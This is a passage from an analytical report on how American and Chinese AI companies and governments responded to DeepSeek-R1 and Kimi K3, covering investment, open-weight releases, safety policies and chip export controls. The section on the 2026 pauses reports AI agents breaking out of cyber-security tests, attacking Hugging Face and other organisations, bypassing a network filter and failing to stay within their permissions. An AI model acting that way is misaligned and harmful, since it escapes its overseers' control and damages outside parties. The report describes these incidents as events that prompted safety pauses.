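OpenAI's actions fit a response to R1 well. In a Reddit Q&A on 31 January 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open models, but that changing this was not its highest priority. He announced an open-weight model at the end of March. OpenAI released two in August, after delays it attributed partly to the need for more safety tests.

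Meta had championed openness but became more cautious about it. Zuckerberg had said that the news about DeepSeek strengthened his belief in open models, but six months later he published a letter saying that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. R1 therefore made openness more attractive to the American company that had avoided it, but did not settle Meta's position.

#### After Kimi K3

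After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, American companies again responded with new models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined score from many tests. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, published its scores for Opus 5 on 24 July, about a week after K3's release.

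No company can train a frontier model in a week, so K3 could have affected only the release date. Taboga discusses the theory that American laboratories keep finished models in reserve and release them when a competitor catches up. He finds no public evidence for this, although the sequence of releases is consistent with it. American companies were releasing models so often in 2026 that a release within days after K3 was probable by chance alone.

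### Chinese companies

DeepSeek threatened its Chinese competitors sooner than its American ones, because it sold to the same customers as the Chinese companies. Most of the entries below come from company announcements. Reuters reported ByteDance's budget for 2025, and the Financial Times reported the one for 2026.

| Company | Before the alarm | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Open Qwen models since 2023 | Qwen2.5-Max on 29 January 2025; a plan to invest 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) over three years, announced on 24 February; Qwen3 in April |
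| ByteDance | Budget of about 150 billion yuan for 2025 | Budget of about 160 billion yuan for 2026 |
| Tencent | Capital expenditure of 77 billion yuan in 2024, more than triple the year before | R1 added to its chatbot and to WeChat search in February 2025 |
| Baidu | Closed models | A promise in February 2025 to open Ernie 4.5, kept on 30 June |
| Moonshot AI | Closed leading models | Open Kimi K2 in July 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026 |
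| Zhipu | Small open models, closed leading ones | Open GLM-4.5 in July 2025 |

Baidu changed its position most clearly. Its founder, Robin Li, had publicly argued that closed models were better and would stay ahead. Within three weeks of the alarm, the company promised to give away its next main model and make its chatbot free. Tencent had its own models but put DeepSeek's into its most popular products. Moonshot and Zhipu began publishing the weights of their best models. Not every open release was a reaction to R1. MiniMax published the weights of its flagship models in mid-January 2025, days before R1 came out.

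Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max, which it claimed beat DeepSeek-V3, on the first day of the lunar new year. Most of China is on holiday then, so the date suggests haste. Alibaba's investment plan came four weeks after the alarm over R1, so it could also be a response. The company said the plan exceeded everything it had spent on cloud computing and AI in the previous ten years. But the press had reported ByteDance's budget by 23 January, before the alarm, and Tencent had tripled its spending before R1 came out.

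Chinese companies were also competing with each other before R1. DeepSeek had set off a price war in May 2024 with an earlier model, V2, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices that month. iFlytek released a reasoning model on 15 January 2025, five days before R1, and trained it entirely on Chinese hardware, according to Mercer and colleagues. Several of the models released in the fortnight after R1 must have been nearly finished when it came out.

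DeepSeek, the follower in this contest, seems to have tried to speed up and failed. Reuters reported in February 2025 that it wanted to release R1's successor, R2, before the planned date in early May. In August the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R2 on chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, had run into persistent technical problems and had gone back to Nvidia's chips for training. DeepSeek released an update of R1 in May and, in August, V3.1, which combined ordinary chat and reasoning in one model. V4 did not arrive until 2026.

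### Which side responded more strongly

Prediction 2 is that the leader works harder than the follower. American companies were far ahead in spending. Alibaba's plan averages 127 billion yuan a year. Adding ByteDance's 2025 budget and Tencent's 2024 spending brings the total to about 350 billion yuan, or roughly $49 billion. The four American companies planned to spend more than six times that amount in 2025.

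The change in spending after the news is a fairer test than these totals. At first, the Chinese response was probably larger in proportion. American companies' spending guidance barely changed from earlier forecasts, while Alibaba's new annual rate was more than three times its average over the previous decade, although that average includes years when it spent little on AI. Later, the American response was larger. ByteDance budgeted about 7% more for 2026 than for 2025, while the four American companies planned a 77% increase.

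This appears to support prediction 2, but a shortage of chips also explains it. In November 2025 Tencent told investors that it would spend less that year than it had planned, and linked this to the supply of AI chips. In the contest model, a follower can always buy more effort at some price. But a company that cannot get chips may spend less than it wants to, so its budget does not show how hard it is trying.

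Chinese developers made larger changes in how they released models. Several made their main models open, giving up direct revenue in exchange for users and influence. Among American leaders, only OpenAI made a comparable change, and its open models were much weaker than the ones it sold.

### Safety rules and testing

Prediction 5 is that learning a rival is close lowers the share of effort that goes into safety. No large developer publishes that share. The available evidence is written policies and reports about testing, neither of which shows how much care a company took overall.

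OpenAI revised its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, on 15 April 2025. A new clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. The clause came less than three months after the release of R1, whose safeguards outside researchers had criticised as weak.

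OpenAI's clause follows the logic of the safety models, in which a rival's carelessness makes a company's own caution less worthwhile. But the idea predates R1. In October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI's clause also names no country, so an American competitor could trigger it as easily as a Chinese one.

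Testing did become shorter. The Financial Times reported on 11 April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. People familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure, and the newspaper named Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as rivals. The Washington Post had reported a similar case in July 2024, six months before R1, when it said OpenAI had fitted the safety tests for GPT-4o, released that May, into about a week. The trend fits prediction 5, but it began before R1, so R1 did not start it.

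Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped the promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition is close to the rule that Armstrong and colleagues derived, in which a leader takes as much care as its lead allows.

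However, the rule depends on the distance to the nearest competitor, and Anthropic's nearest competitors were in California. Epoch AI's index put the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones that winter. A Chinese company could have fallen another year behind without increasing Anthropic's lead over OpenAI or Google.

Some decisions were more cautious. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cyber-security risk as a precaution, although it had not established that the model met the definition. In September it placed GPT-6 Astra in its top risk category, "Critical", and restricted the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Chinese open-weight models were then only months behind by some measures, and prediction 5 implies that standards would slip under those conditions.

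### The pauses of August and September 2026

Companies also stopped some of their work. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, models that act on their own over many steps, broke out of a cyber-security test and attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The company said on 31 August that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

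On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Musk posted his support. Three days later, Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

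Later that month OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had bypassed a network filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

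Prediction 6 allows for restraint between close rivals if both see a large enough danger. These pauses are evidence for it. The companies accepted delays at the height of competition because they feared what the models might do. The pauses also began without any agreement, as Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model predicts when the danger is high enough for a leader to slow down alone.

Two things weaken the case. First, each company was reacting to damage that its own systems had done or might do, and faced possible lawsuits and regulatory action. A company would guard against these even if it had no rivals. Second, the companies that held back were American. DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August and V4.1 Flash in September, and Xiaomi released new open-weight models on 22 September. Chinese developers had not suffered incidents like those at OpenAI, so these releases do not show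 that they would have refused to slow down. But the pauses are better evidence about rivalry between American laboratories than about rivalry between the two countries.

### Whether American rivalry explains the same events

American companies might have done nearly all of this even if DeepSeek had never released R1. Oreskovic wrote on 29 January 2025 that ChatGPT had set off an arms race among Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, each of which believed its future depended on owning enough computing power. Fortune had reported in October 2024 that the big technology companies were about to raise their AI spending again. When Meta announced its much larger budget for 2026, Goldman described the company as trying to catch up with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

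The clearest case of a company speeding up in response to a competitor also involves two American companies. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 to strong reviews. At the start of December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, postponed other projects and moved people to work on ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, earlier than planned, according to press reports. After R1, Altman had promised faster releases but mostly kept to the existing schedule.

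This explanation accounts for spending plans, which changed little in February 2025, and for the shorter tests, which had begun by May 2024. It explains openness less well. OpenAI faced no new pressure from American competitors to release weights, since Meta had been publishing the Llama models for two years without OpenAI following. Yet Altman publicly changed his position within days of the alarm. The display of reasoning steps is a similar case, and part of the price cuts may be too.

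Jassy's answer to a question about DeepSeek shows why the two explanations are hard to separate completely. PYMNTS's *Amazon Pledges $26B Quarterly for GenAI and Retail Overhaul* reports that he expected "a lot of leapfrogging between us", meaning everyone building frontier models. For a company in that position, DeepSeek was one more competitor in a crowded field. The Tullock contest predicts that each existing player spends slightly less when a competitor enters, but the American companies did not spend less.

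Even without R1, American companies would still have faced competition from China. When OpenAI announced Stargate, six days before the alarm, it said that the project would "secure American leadership in AI". Chinese models had made most of their gains on American models during 2024, and people seeking support for very large data centres were already citing the rivalry. The evidence makes it unlikely that R1 caused the American spending boom, but it cannot show how large the boom would have been if China had still been two years behind.

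## What governments called for and what they did

Within days of the alarm over R1, members of Congress and the chief executive of Anthropic asked for tighter limits on chip sales to China. The US government tightened them several times in 2025. By the end of the year, it had reversed the most important of these restrictions and agreed to allow the sale to China of a chip more powerful than any DeepSeek says it used for R1. The calls for tighter limits show what people thought R1 meant. The government's measures are a better test of prediction 4, that obstruction becomes more attractive near parity, because they show which restrictions it would adopt despite their drawbacks.

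### Calls in Washington

On 26 January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" on X, which became the best-known label for the event. *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, rejected the comparison because DeepSeek relied on American chips and research, whereas the Soviet Union built Sputnik largely without American expertise. It also argued that a satellite launch is a single demonstration, while AI developers keep overtaking each other.

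President Trump told House Republicans on 27 January that DeepSeek's release "should be a wake-up call for our industries", but in the same passage he called the cheaper method a positive development, according to the American Presidency Project's transcript. He reasoned that American companies could use it to get the same result for less money. He added that nobody knew whether the claims were true, and he did not mention export controls. He expected cheaper methods to reduce spending, which is the opposite of prediction 3.

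Meyer (2025) wrote in Fortune that DeepSeek seemed to have blindsided the administration. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, responded that R1 proved Trump was right to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks thought had held American companies back.

Members of Congress were quicker to ask for obstruction. On 27 January Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, demanded stronger controls on the technologies behind DeepSeek's systems, according to Gulf News' *DeepSeek's AI model tests limits of US restrictions on Nvidia chips*. Two days later he and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to the national security adviser (House Select Committee on China, 2025). They asked the government to restrict the H20, the slower chip that Nvidia could still sell to China, to stop federal agencies from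 buying systems based on Chinese models, and to require strict licensing of chip sales to countries such as Singapore. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but this figure is based on where customers were billed. Most of the goods went elsewhere, and the figure does not establish that the chips reached China.

McKay reports in *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls* that Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told senators the same week that he favoured stronger controls backed by tariffs. Six months later, Lutnick defended the sale of H20s.

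Members of Congress also introduced bills.

| Bill | Introduced | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupling America's AI Capabilities from China Act | January 2025 | Ban trade in AI technology with China |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | February 2025 | Remove DeepSeek's app from federal devices |
| Chip Security Act | May 2025 | Require advanced chips to verify their location |
| GAIN AI Act | 2025 | Give American buyers priority over Chinese ones |
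| AI Overwatch Act | December 2025 | Require notice to Congress before chip exports |
| MATCH Act | 2026 | Bring allies' export controls into line with American ones |

Little of this became law in 2025. The annual defence act passed that December required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems, but Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act from the same legislation. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, which campaigns to protect American industry, describes a House hearing at which Moolenaar said Chinese developers relied on Western models. A witness there recommended the AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts.

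In April 2025 Moolenaar's committee, the House Select Committee on China, published a report accusing DeepSeek of passing Americans' data to the Chinese state (summarised in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025). Moolenaar told Axios that the case for a ban was very similar to the one against TikTok (*Moolenaar talks TikTok, DeepSeek and export controls*, 2025). In May the committee welcomed a larger budget for the bureau that enforces export controls, an increase its DeepSeek investigation had recommended (House Select Committee on China, 2025). In January 2026 Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick about Nvidia's dealings with DeepSeek and alleged that the Chinese military had later acquired the technology, according to The Tribune's *US lawmaker flags Nvidia tech use by China's PLA*.

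#### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

In February 2025 the White House invited comments on a planned AI strategy, and it reported receiving more than 10,000 (White House, 2025). According to *Just Security*'s overview, nearly all the major submissions mentioned China, and several asked for a stronger export-control bureau.

Anthropic replied on 6 March. It asked for tighter chip controls and government oversight of national-security tests on models, according to Jones (2025) in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* reports that Anthropic also argued, based on R1, that the model would give out information about biological weapons and that the H20 chip was well suited to generating text, which reasoning models do in large quantities.

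In a submission of 13 March signed by its head of global affairs, OpenAI said that DeepSeek showed the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing" (Lehane, 2025). It called DeepSeek state-controlled, although a private hedge fund owns the company. OpenAI wanted to keep the three-tier structure of Biden's January 2025 chip rule but move more countries into the top tier and abolish caps on how much computing power they could buy. It also wanted federal law to override state rules on the safety of advanced models. State legislators had proposed 781 AI bills that year, and OpenAI argued that such laws would burden American developers more than Chinese ones.

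That last request follows the logic of prediction 5 by citing a close rival as a reason for lighter safety rules. But OpenAI had opposed California's main safety bill in August 2024, five months before R1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for stronger chip controls at the start of January 2025, and Moolenaar's committee had written to the Commerce Department about them on 2 January. R1 gave all three a new argument for what they already wanted, so their calls are weak evidence that it changed their positions.

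### The argument over export controls

#### That the controls failed

The strongest version of this view is that a chip shortage forces engineers to find better methods, which outlast the shortage. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued on 29 January that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress, while overly broad rules cost American companies sales. Kahn's *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (2025) quotes Angela Zhang, a law professor, who called China's efficiency gains a direct response to the restrictions. DeepSeek's own design is evidence for this, because the company arranged V3's training around the slow communication between H800 chips.

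In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published on 29 January, Amodei replied that V3 was no cheaper than the usual trend would predict. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, so he expected a model of the same quality to cost three to four times less by then. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by enough to lower the cost by another factor of two, so it should have cost six to eight times less. He gave Sonnet's cost only as "a few $10M's". If that means $30–45 million, V3's $5.6 million was five to eight times less, which fits his claim.

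Amodei's calculation is plausible, but it depends on figures that outsiders cannot check, including his judgement of how much worse V3 was. He also runs a competitor of DeepSeek. Even if he is right about the trend, DeepSeek had to work to keep up with it using fewer chips, and the shortage may have determined which improvements it looked for.

#### That the controls work with a delay

Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, told Bloomberg that R1 was a delayed effect of the failed October 2022 rules, and that the success of the October 2023 rules would soon be visible. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, likewise told Congress that DeepSeek had probably obtained its H800s before the 2023 rules took effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money.

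DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion, and Amodei thought a country could hide purchases of that size. But he expected the most powerful systems of 2026 and 2027 to need tens of billions of dollars and millions of chips, which would be much harder to smuggle. If China could not get those chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time.

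More chips help even a developer with efficient methods. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted by Kahn, said they allow more experiments, more attempts at each answer, and groups of models that correct one another. CSIS expected the chip shortage to hurt most when Chinese companies tried to serve large numbers of customers, but also thought export controls "cannot kill innovation" and should become narrower.

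Amodei concluded that R1 made export controls more important. In the Tullock contest, a cheaper method that both sides adopt does not change the gain from obstruction, because the ratio of their costs stays the same. The model supports Amodei's conclusion only if the gap has narrowed or the prize has grown. He played down the narrowing, since he thought many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership were exaggerated. His argument depends on a larger prize, because he believed that a temporary lead in very powerful AI could become a lasting military advantage.

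#### That selling chips keeps China dependent

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50%. On this view, Chinese customers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips will buy Huawei's, and Huawei can use the revenue to improve its products and later sell them around the world. Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia's chips, by contrast, will find it expensive to switch. Lutnick made a similar argument in July 2025, when he said that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

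DeepSeek reportedly returned to Nvidia's chips after failing to train R2 on Huawei's, which suggests that the dependence on Nvidia was real and that a ban would hurt. A seller gains influence only by supplying the computing power that the buyer wants, and it must threaten to stop supplying it in order to use that influence.

#### Evidence that would separate the three views

| View | What should happen if it is right | What has happened |
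|---|---|---|
| The controls failed or spurred efficiency | China keeps catching up while chips stay scarce, and finds savings that American companies miss | China fell further behind on Epoch AI's index in 2025, but Robert Lea's estimate of the gap in test scores shrank from 15% to 3% in 2026 |
| The controls work with a delay | The gap widens as American companies install chips that China cannot buy, and Chinese companies run short | The index gap more than doubled in 2025, Tencent spent less than it had planned, and Moonshot stopped taking subscribers in July 2026 |
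| Sales keep China dependent | Chinese companies buy American chips whenever they can, and domestic chip makers grow slowly | Nvidia sold few H20s to China after the ban ended, because Beijing steered buyers to domestic chips |

The evidence for shortages is fairly strong, because two companies acted on them. It is much less certain that the shortages have slowed the best Chinese models. Smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and distillation could all keep the gap small even if the controls worked as intended. Anthropic made this argument in a later post, calling the controls incredibly successful and attributing China's closeness to talent, loopholes and the extraction of American companies' work. But no gap could count as evidence against the controls if a wide one is taken as proof that they work and a narrow one as proof that someone evaded them.

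A better test would compare how much computing each model took. If Chinese companies reached a given score with far less computing than American companies did at the same date, the chip shortage probably made them more efficient. If they used about as much, they had obtained enough chips despite the shortage. DeepSeek published its chip-hours for V3 and R1, but American companies rarely publish theirs.

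### What Washington did

| Date | Measure | Effect on China's access to American technology |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | Executive order on AI | None |
| 9 April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tighter |
| 13 May 2025 | Withdrawal of the January 2025 chip rule | Possibly looser, through other countries |
| Late May to early July 2025 | Limits on chip-design software, later lifted | Tighter, then as before |
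| 14 July 2025 | Promise of licences for the H20 | Looser |
| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan | None directly |
| Late September to November 2025 | Controls on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, later suspended | Tighter, then as before |
| 8 December 2025 | Permission to sell the H200 | Looser than before R1 |

The White House issued *Executive Order 14179* (2025) on 23 January, four days before the alarm over DeepSeek-R1 began, so the order was not a response to it. On 20 January, his first day in office, Trump had cancelled Biden's AI order, as the Republican platform had promised in 2024, and ordered a review of export controls. Executive Order 14179 then revoked policies that agencies had adopted under Biden's order, with the stated purpose of developing AI systems free of "ideological bias". It also required a plan for American dominance within 180 days, according to the Economic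 Policy Institute's *EO Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*.

#### The H20 ban of April 2025

The H20 licence requirement is the best candidate for an act of obstruction prompted by R1. Nvidia told investors on 15 April that the government had informed it of the rule six days earlier. The rule covered the H20 and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or its speed of communication with other chips. These features matter more for running reasoning models than for training them. The House committee and Anthropic had asked for controls on the H20. Reuters had reported in February that Chinese companies were ordering more H20s to meet demand for DeepSeek's models, so R1 had made the chip more valuable to them.

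The ban has other possible explanations. Bloomberg reported in January that officials had been considering the idea since the Biden administration. The government's stated reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and it introduced the rule during a tariff war. *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2025) shows that the committee's report came out a week after Nvidia learned of the ban, so the report did not cause it. R1 probably helped turn an existing proposal into policy.

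Because of the ban, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments and could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. The US government accepted these losses to the country's most valuable chip company less than three months after the alarm over R1, which matches prediction 4.

#### The chip rule and the reversal on the H20

In May the Commerce Department withdrew the Biden administration's worldwide chip rule two days before companies had to comply. Anthropic's *Securing America's Compute Advantage* had defended the rule and cited DeepSeek's use of chips bought before earlier controls. The department said the rule would have overwhelmed companies with paperwork and offended friendly countries by placing them in a second tier. CSIS had warned in its response to R1 that the roughly 150 countries in that tier would build their own industries or turn to China.

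The withdrawal was partly another way to compete, because officials wanted other countries to build on American chips. On the same day, they warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could breach American rules. The withdrawal made it easier for chips to reach China through other countries but did not allow sales to China itself.

Nvidia announced on 14 July that the US government had promised to grant licences to sell the H20 in China, reversing its earlier policy. Lutnick said that the decision was part of a deal over magnets, which China makes from rare earths, metals used in cars, weapons and electronics. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from these sales.

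Nine days after Nvidia's announcement, the administration published its AI Action Plan. The January order had set the deadline, so the plan would have existed without R1, but parts of it fit a closer race. It called for ways to verify the location of advanced chips and new controls on components of chipmaking tools. It supported American open-weight models because they could become global standards, and it directed the government to study Chinese models. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed much of it but maintained that the country still needed strict export controls. The plan also called for better enforcement of chip controls, although the government agreed to relax them that same month.

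Officials and legislators also used competition with China as an argument against AI regulation at home. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an order directing federal lawyers to challenge such laws. This fits prediction 5, but American companies had been lobbying against state rules before R1, and nearly every senator rejected the first attempt.

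#### The H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25%. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power and more than three times the October 2023 limit. The announcement did not extend to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A Commerce Department rule made the change official in January 2026. It set up case-by-case review, required the chips to be tested in the United States and capped sales to China at half of what American customers bought.

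Few chips reached China. Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that the government had approved small amounts, that it had not yet earned any revenue from them, and that it did not know whether China would allow the imports. In July 2026 reports still described exports as "minimal". The decision therefore shows which sales Washington was willing to allow, but not what would have happened to the gap if Chinese companies had received the chips.

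### Why the loosening is awkward for prediction 4

By the end of 2025, Washington was offering China better chips than it had allowed before R1. Prediction 4 implies the opposite, because the leader in a Tullock contest gains more from raising the follower's costs when its advantage is smaller. With a prize of 100, doubling those costs gains the leader 15.0 when its advantage is 4 and 19.6 when its advantage is 2. A government that believed the gap had closed should therefore have accepted more difficulty to keep the controls.

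However, the cost of retaliation also grew. China had responded to American tariffs in April 2025 by requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths, and it refines about 90% of the world's supply. Some American car factories soon ran short of rare-earth magnets. In the example above, the gain from obstruction rises by only 4.6 as the gap narrows, so any larger rise in the cost of retaliation would outweigh it. If retaliation costs more than about 20, obstruction is not worthwhile at any gap.

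The order of events supports this explanation. The United States restricted sales of chip-design software in May and lifted the restriction in July after talks about rare earths. In late September it extended its controls to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, and China answered in October with much wider limits on rare earths. Trump and President Xi Jinping met on 30 October, and each side suspended its new rules for a year. China, the follower, had successfully used obstruction against the United States, the leader.

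Industry pressure also mattered. Huang met Trump shortly before the reversal in July, and the payments of 15% and 25% gave the government a direct interest in sales. Neither fact relates to how close the rivals were. The contest model treats the leader as one player, but Nvidia profits from selling to both sides, while Anthropic wants its Chinese competitors to have fewer chips.

Progress by Chinese chip makers may also have made the controls less effective. Bloomberg reported that the White House approved the H200 partly because it thought Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance. A ban does little to raise a rival's costs if the rival can buy a substitute at home. Obstruction is more valuable when the two countries' models are close but less valuable when their chips are, and R1 provided new information only about models.

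Yotov et al. predict that a leader will block technology transfers more readily when the gap is large, so loosening controls after the gap narrows fits their model better. But Epoch AI's index shows that the American lead grew during 2025. A government that followed the index could have relaxed the controls because it was further ahead, as the Tullock contest predicts. Officials did not make that argument. They talked about magnets, market share and Huawei, so trade bargaining and doubts about the controls' effectiveness are more likely causes.

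### Bans on DeepSeek and European investment

Other governments acted within days, mostly against DeepSeek's app.

| Government | Date | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | The data-protection authority blocks DeepSeek from handling Italians' data |
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | Ban in government agencies |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Ban on all government systems and devices |
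| South Korea | February 2025 | Several ministries block it, and new downloads stop until late April |
| Czech Republic | 9 July 2025 | Ban throughout the public administration |

The governments cited privacy and security, because DeepSeek stores users' data on servers in China. These concerns apply to the company's app and online service, but not to a copy of the model running on a user's machine. The Czech cyber-security agency exempted open models that ran locally without contacting DeepSeek. The bans reduced DeepSeek's users somewhat but not its supply of chips, and governments would have had the same reasons to ban a popular Chinese app that was years behind US models. The bans are evidence of how quickly officials noticed the app, but they have little bearing on prediction 4.

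Europe's largest announcements came at the Paris AI summit of 10–11 February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in France. The European Commission announced InvestAI, which aimed to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. Companies had pledged €150 billion of the InvestAI total, so at most €50 billion would be public money.

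Two weeks is too short to arrange sums like these, and France had been planning the summit for months. R1 could have influenced how leaders presented the plans. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the summit that the race was far from over. R1's cheap, published method made that easier to believe, since it suggested that a region with less money than the United States could still compete. In the Tullock contest, a distant competitor spends more when its costs fall relative to the leader's, but American companies could also use R1's method for free.

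### China's response

Chinese leaders noticed Liang before most American investors did. On 20 January 2025, the day of R1's release, he attended a meeting at which Premier Li Qiang asked experts and business leaders for their views. That invitation cannot have been a response to R1. On 17 February, probably because of R1, he also joined Xi's meeting with the heads of large private companies, including Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma.

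Much of the Chinese state money also came before the alarm over R1. A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) was registered on 17 January, and on 23 January the state-owned Bank of China promised the AI industry a trillion yuan of financing over five years. In March the government announced a venture fund that would try to attract about a trillion yuan over 20 years for AI and other technologies. In August it published "AI Plus", a plan to spread AI through the economy. China was already increasing its efforts, and as with the American budgets, it is hard to tell how much R1 contributed.

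More surprisingly, when Washington agreed to allow sales of the H20 again, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over security risks and discouraged companies from buying the chip. Brussels Report says that in August 2025 China asked publicly owned computing centres to buy more than half their chips from domestic suppliers. That autumn, Huang said Nvidia was "100% out of China". In November, Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres would have to use only domestic chips.

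Refusing better chips raises a follower's costs, but the contest model can still explain the refusal if the follower expects the leader to cut it off later. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader's advantage is 2 while China buys American chips, 3 if China relies on its own, and 8 if the supply stops before China is ready. China's expected payoffs are then 11.1, 6.3 and 1.2, so it does better with its own chips if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above about 49%. The US government had banned the H20 and allowed it again within about three months, so Chinese officials had reason to doubt the supply. The ban may have done lasting damage to the argument for keeping China dependent, because it showed buyers the risk of relying on Nvidia.

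### After Kimi K3

The debate returned in July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and Alibaba released a new model. On 22 July, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Alibaba owns the newspaper he writes for, and K3's published scores probably made it look closer to the American models than it was. Policymakers in Washington still took the possibility seriously. Chow describes them as unsure how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to persuade other countries to use American technology.

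In January 2025, the debate was mostly about chips. By July 2026, it had shifted to the models themselves and included an open letter on open weights. In the contest model, restricting Chinese models would reduce the follower's share of the prize rather than raise its costs. It could also keep American companies from building products on a rival's models. OpenAI raised concerns about the use of such models in critical infrastructure in its March 2025 submission.

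Such a restriction would be hard to enforce because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The government could act only against cloud companies that offer the models or businesses that use them openly. A restriction would also harm American users, since companies outside the AI industry would lose some of the benefit from cheap models that Zhao valued at about $200 billion. Because it would protect American developers from their cheapest competitors, those developers' warnings about security need independent evidence.

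#### The dialogue of September 2026

The two governments had held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the other term.

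Prediction 6 is that close rivals may hold back if both see a large enough shared danger. The US–China dialogue came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and in the same month that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models, so fear of accidents is a plausible motive. But the dialogue also followed a year of bargaining over tariffs and rare earths, and Trump and Xi announced it alongside trade agreements, so either government could have wanted better relations for reasons unrelated to AI.

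In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can slow down together only if each notices quickly when the other speeds up. A government can use an incident channel to learn about accidents after they happen, but not to see what the other side is training. Neither country agreed to limit development, and the day after the American announcement Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".
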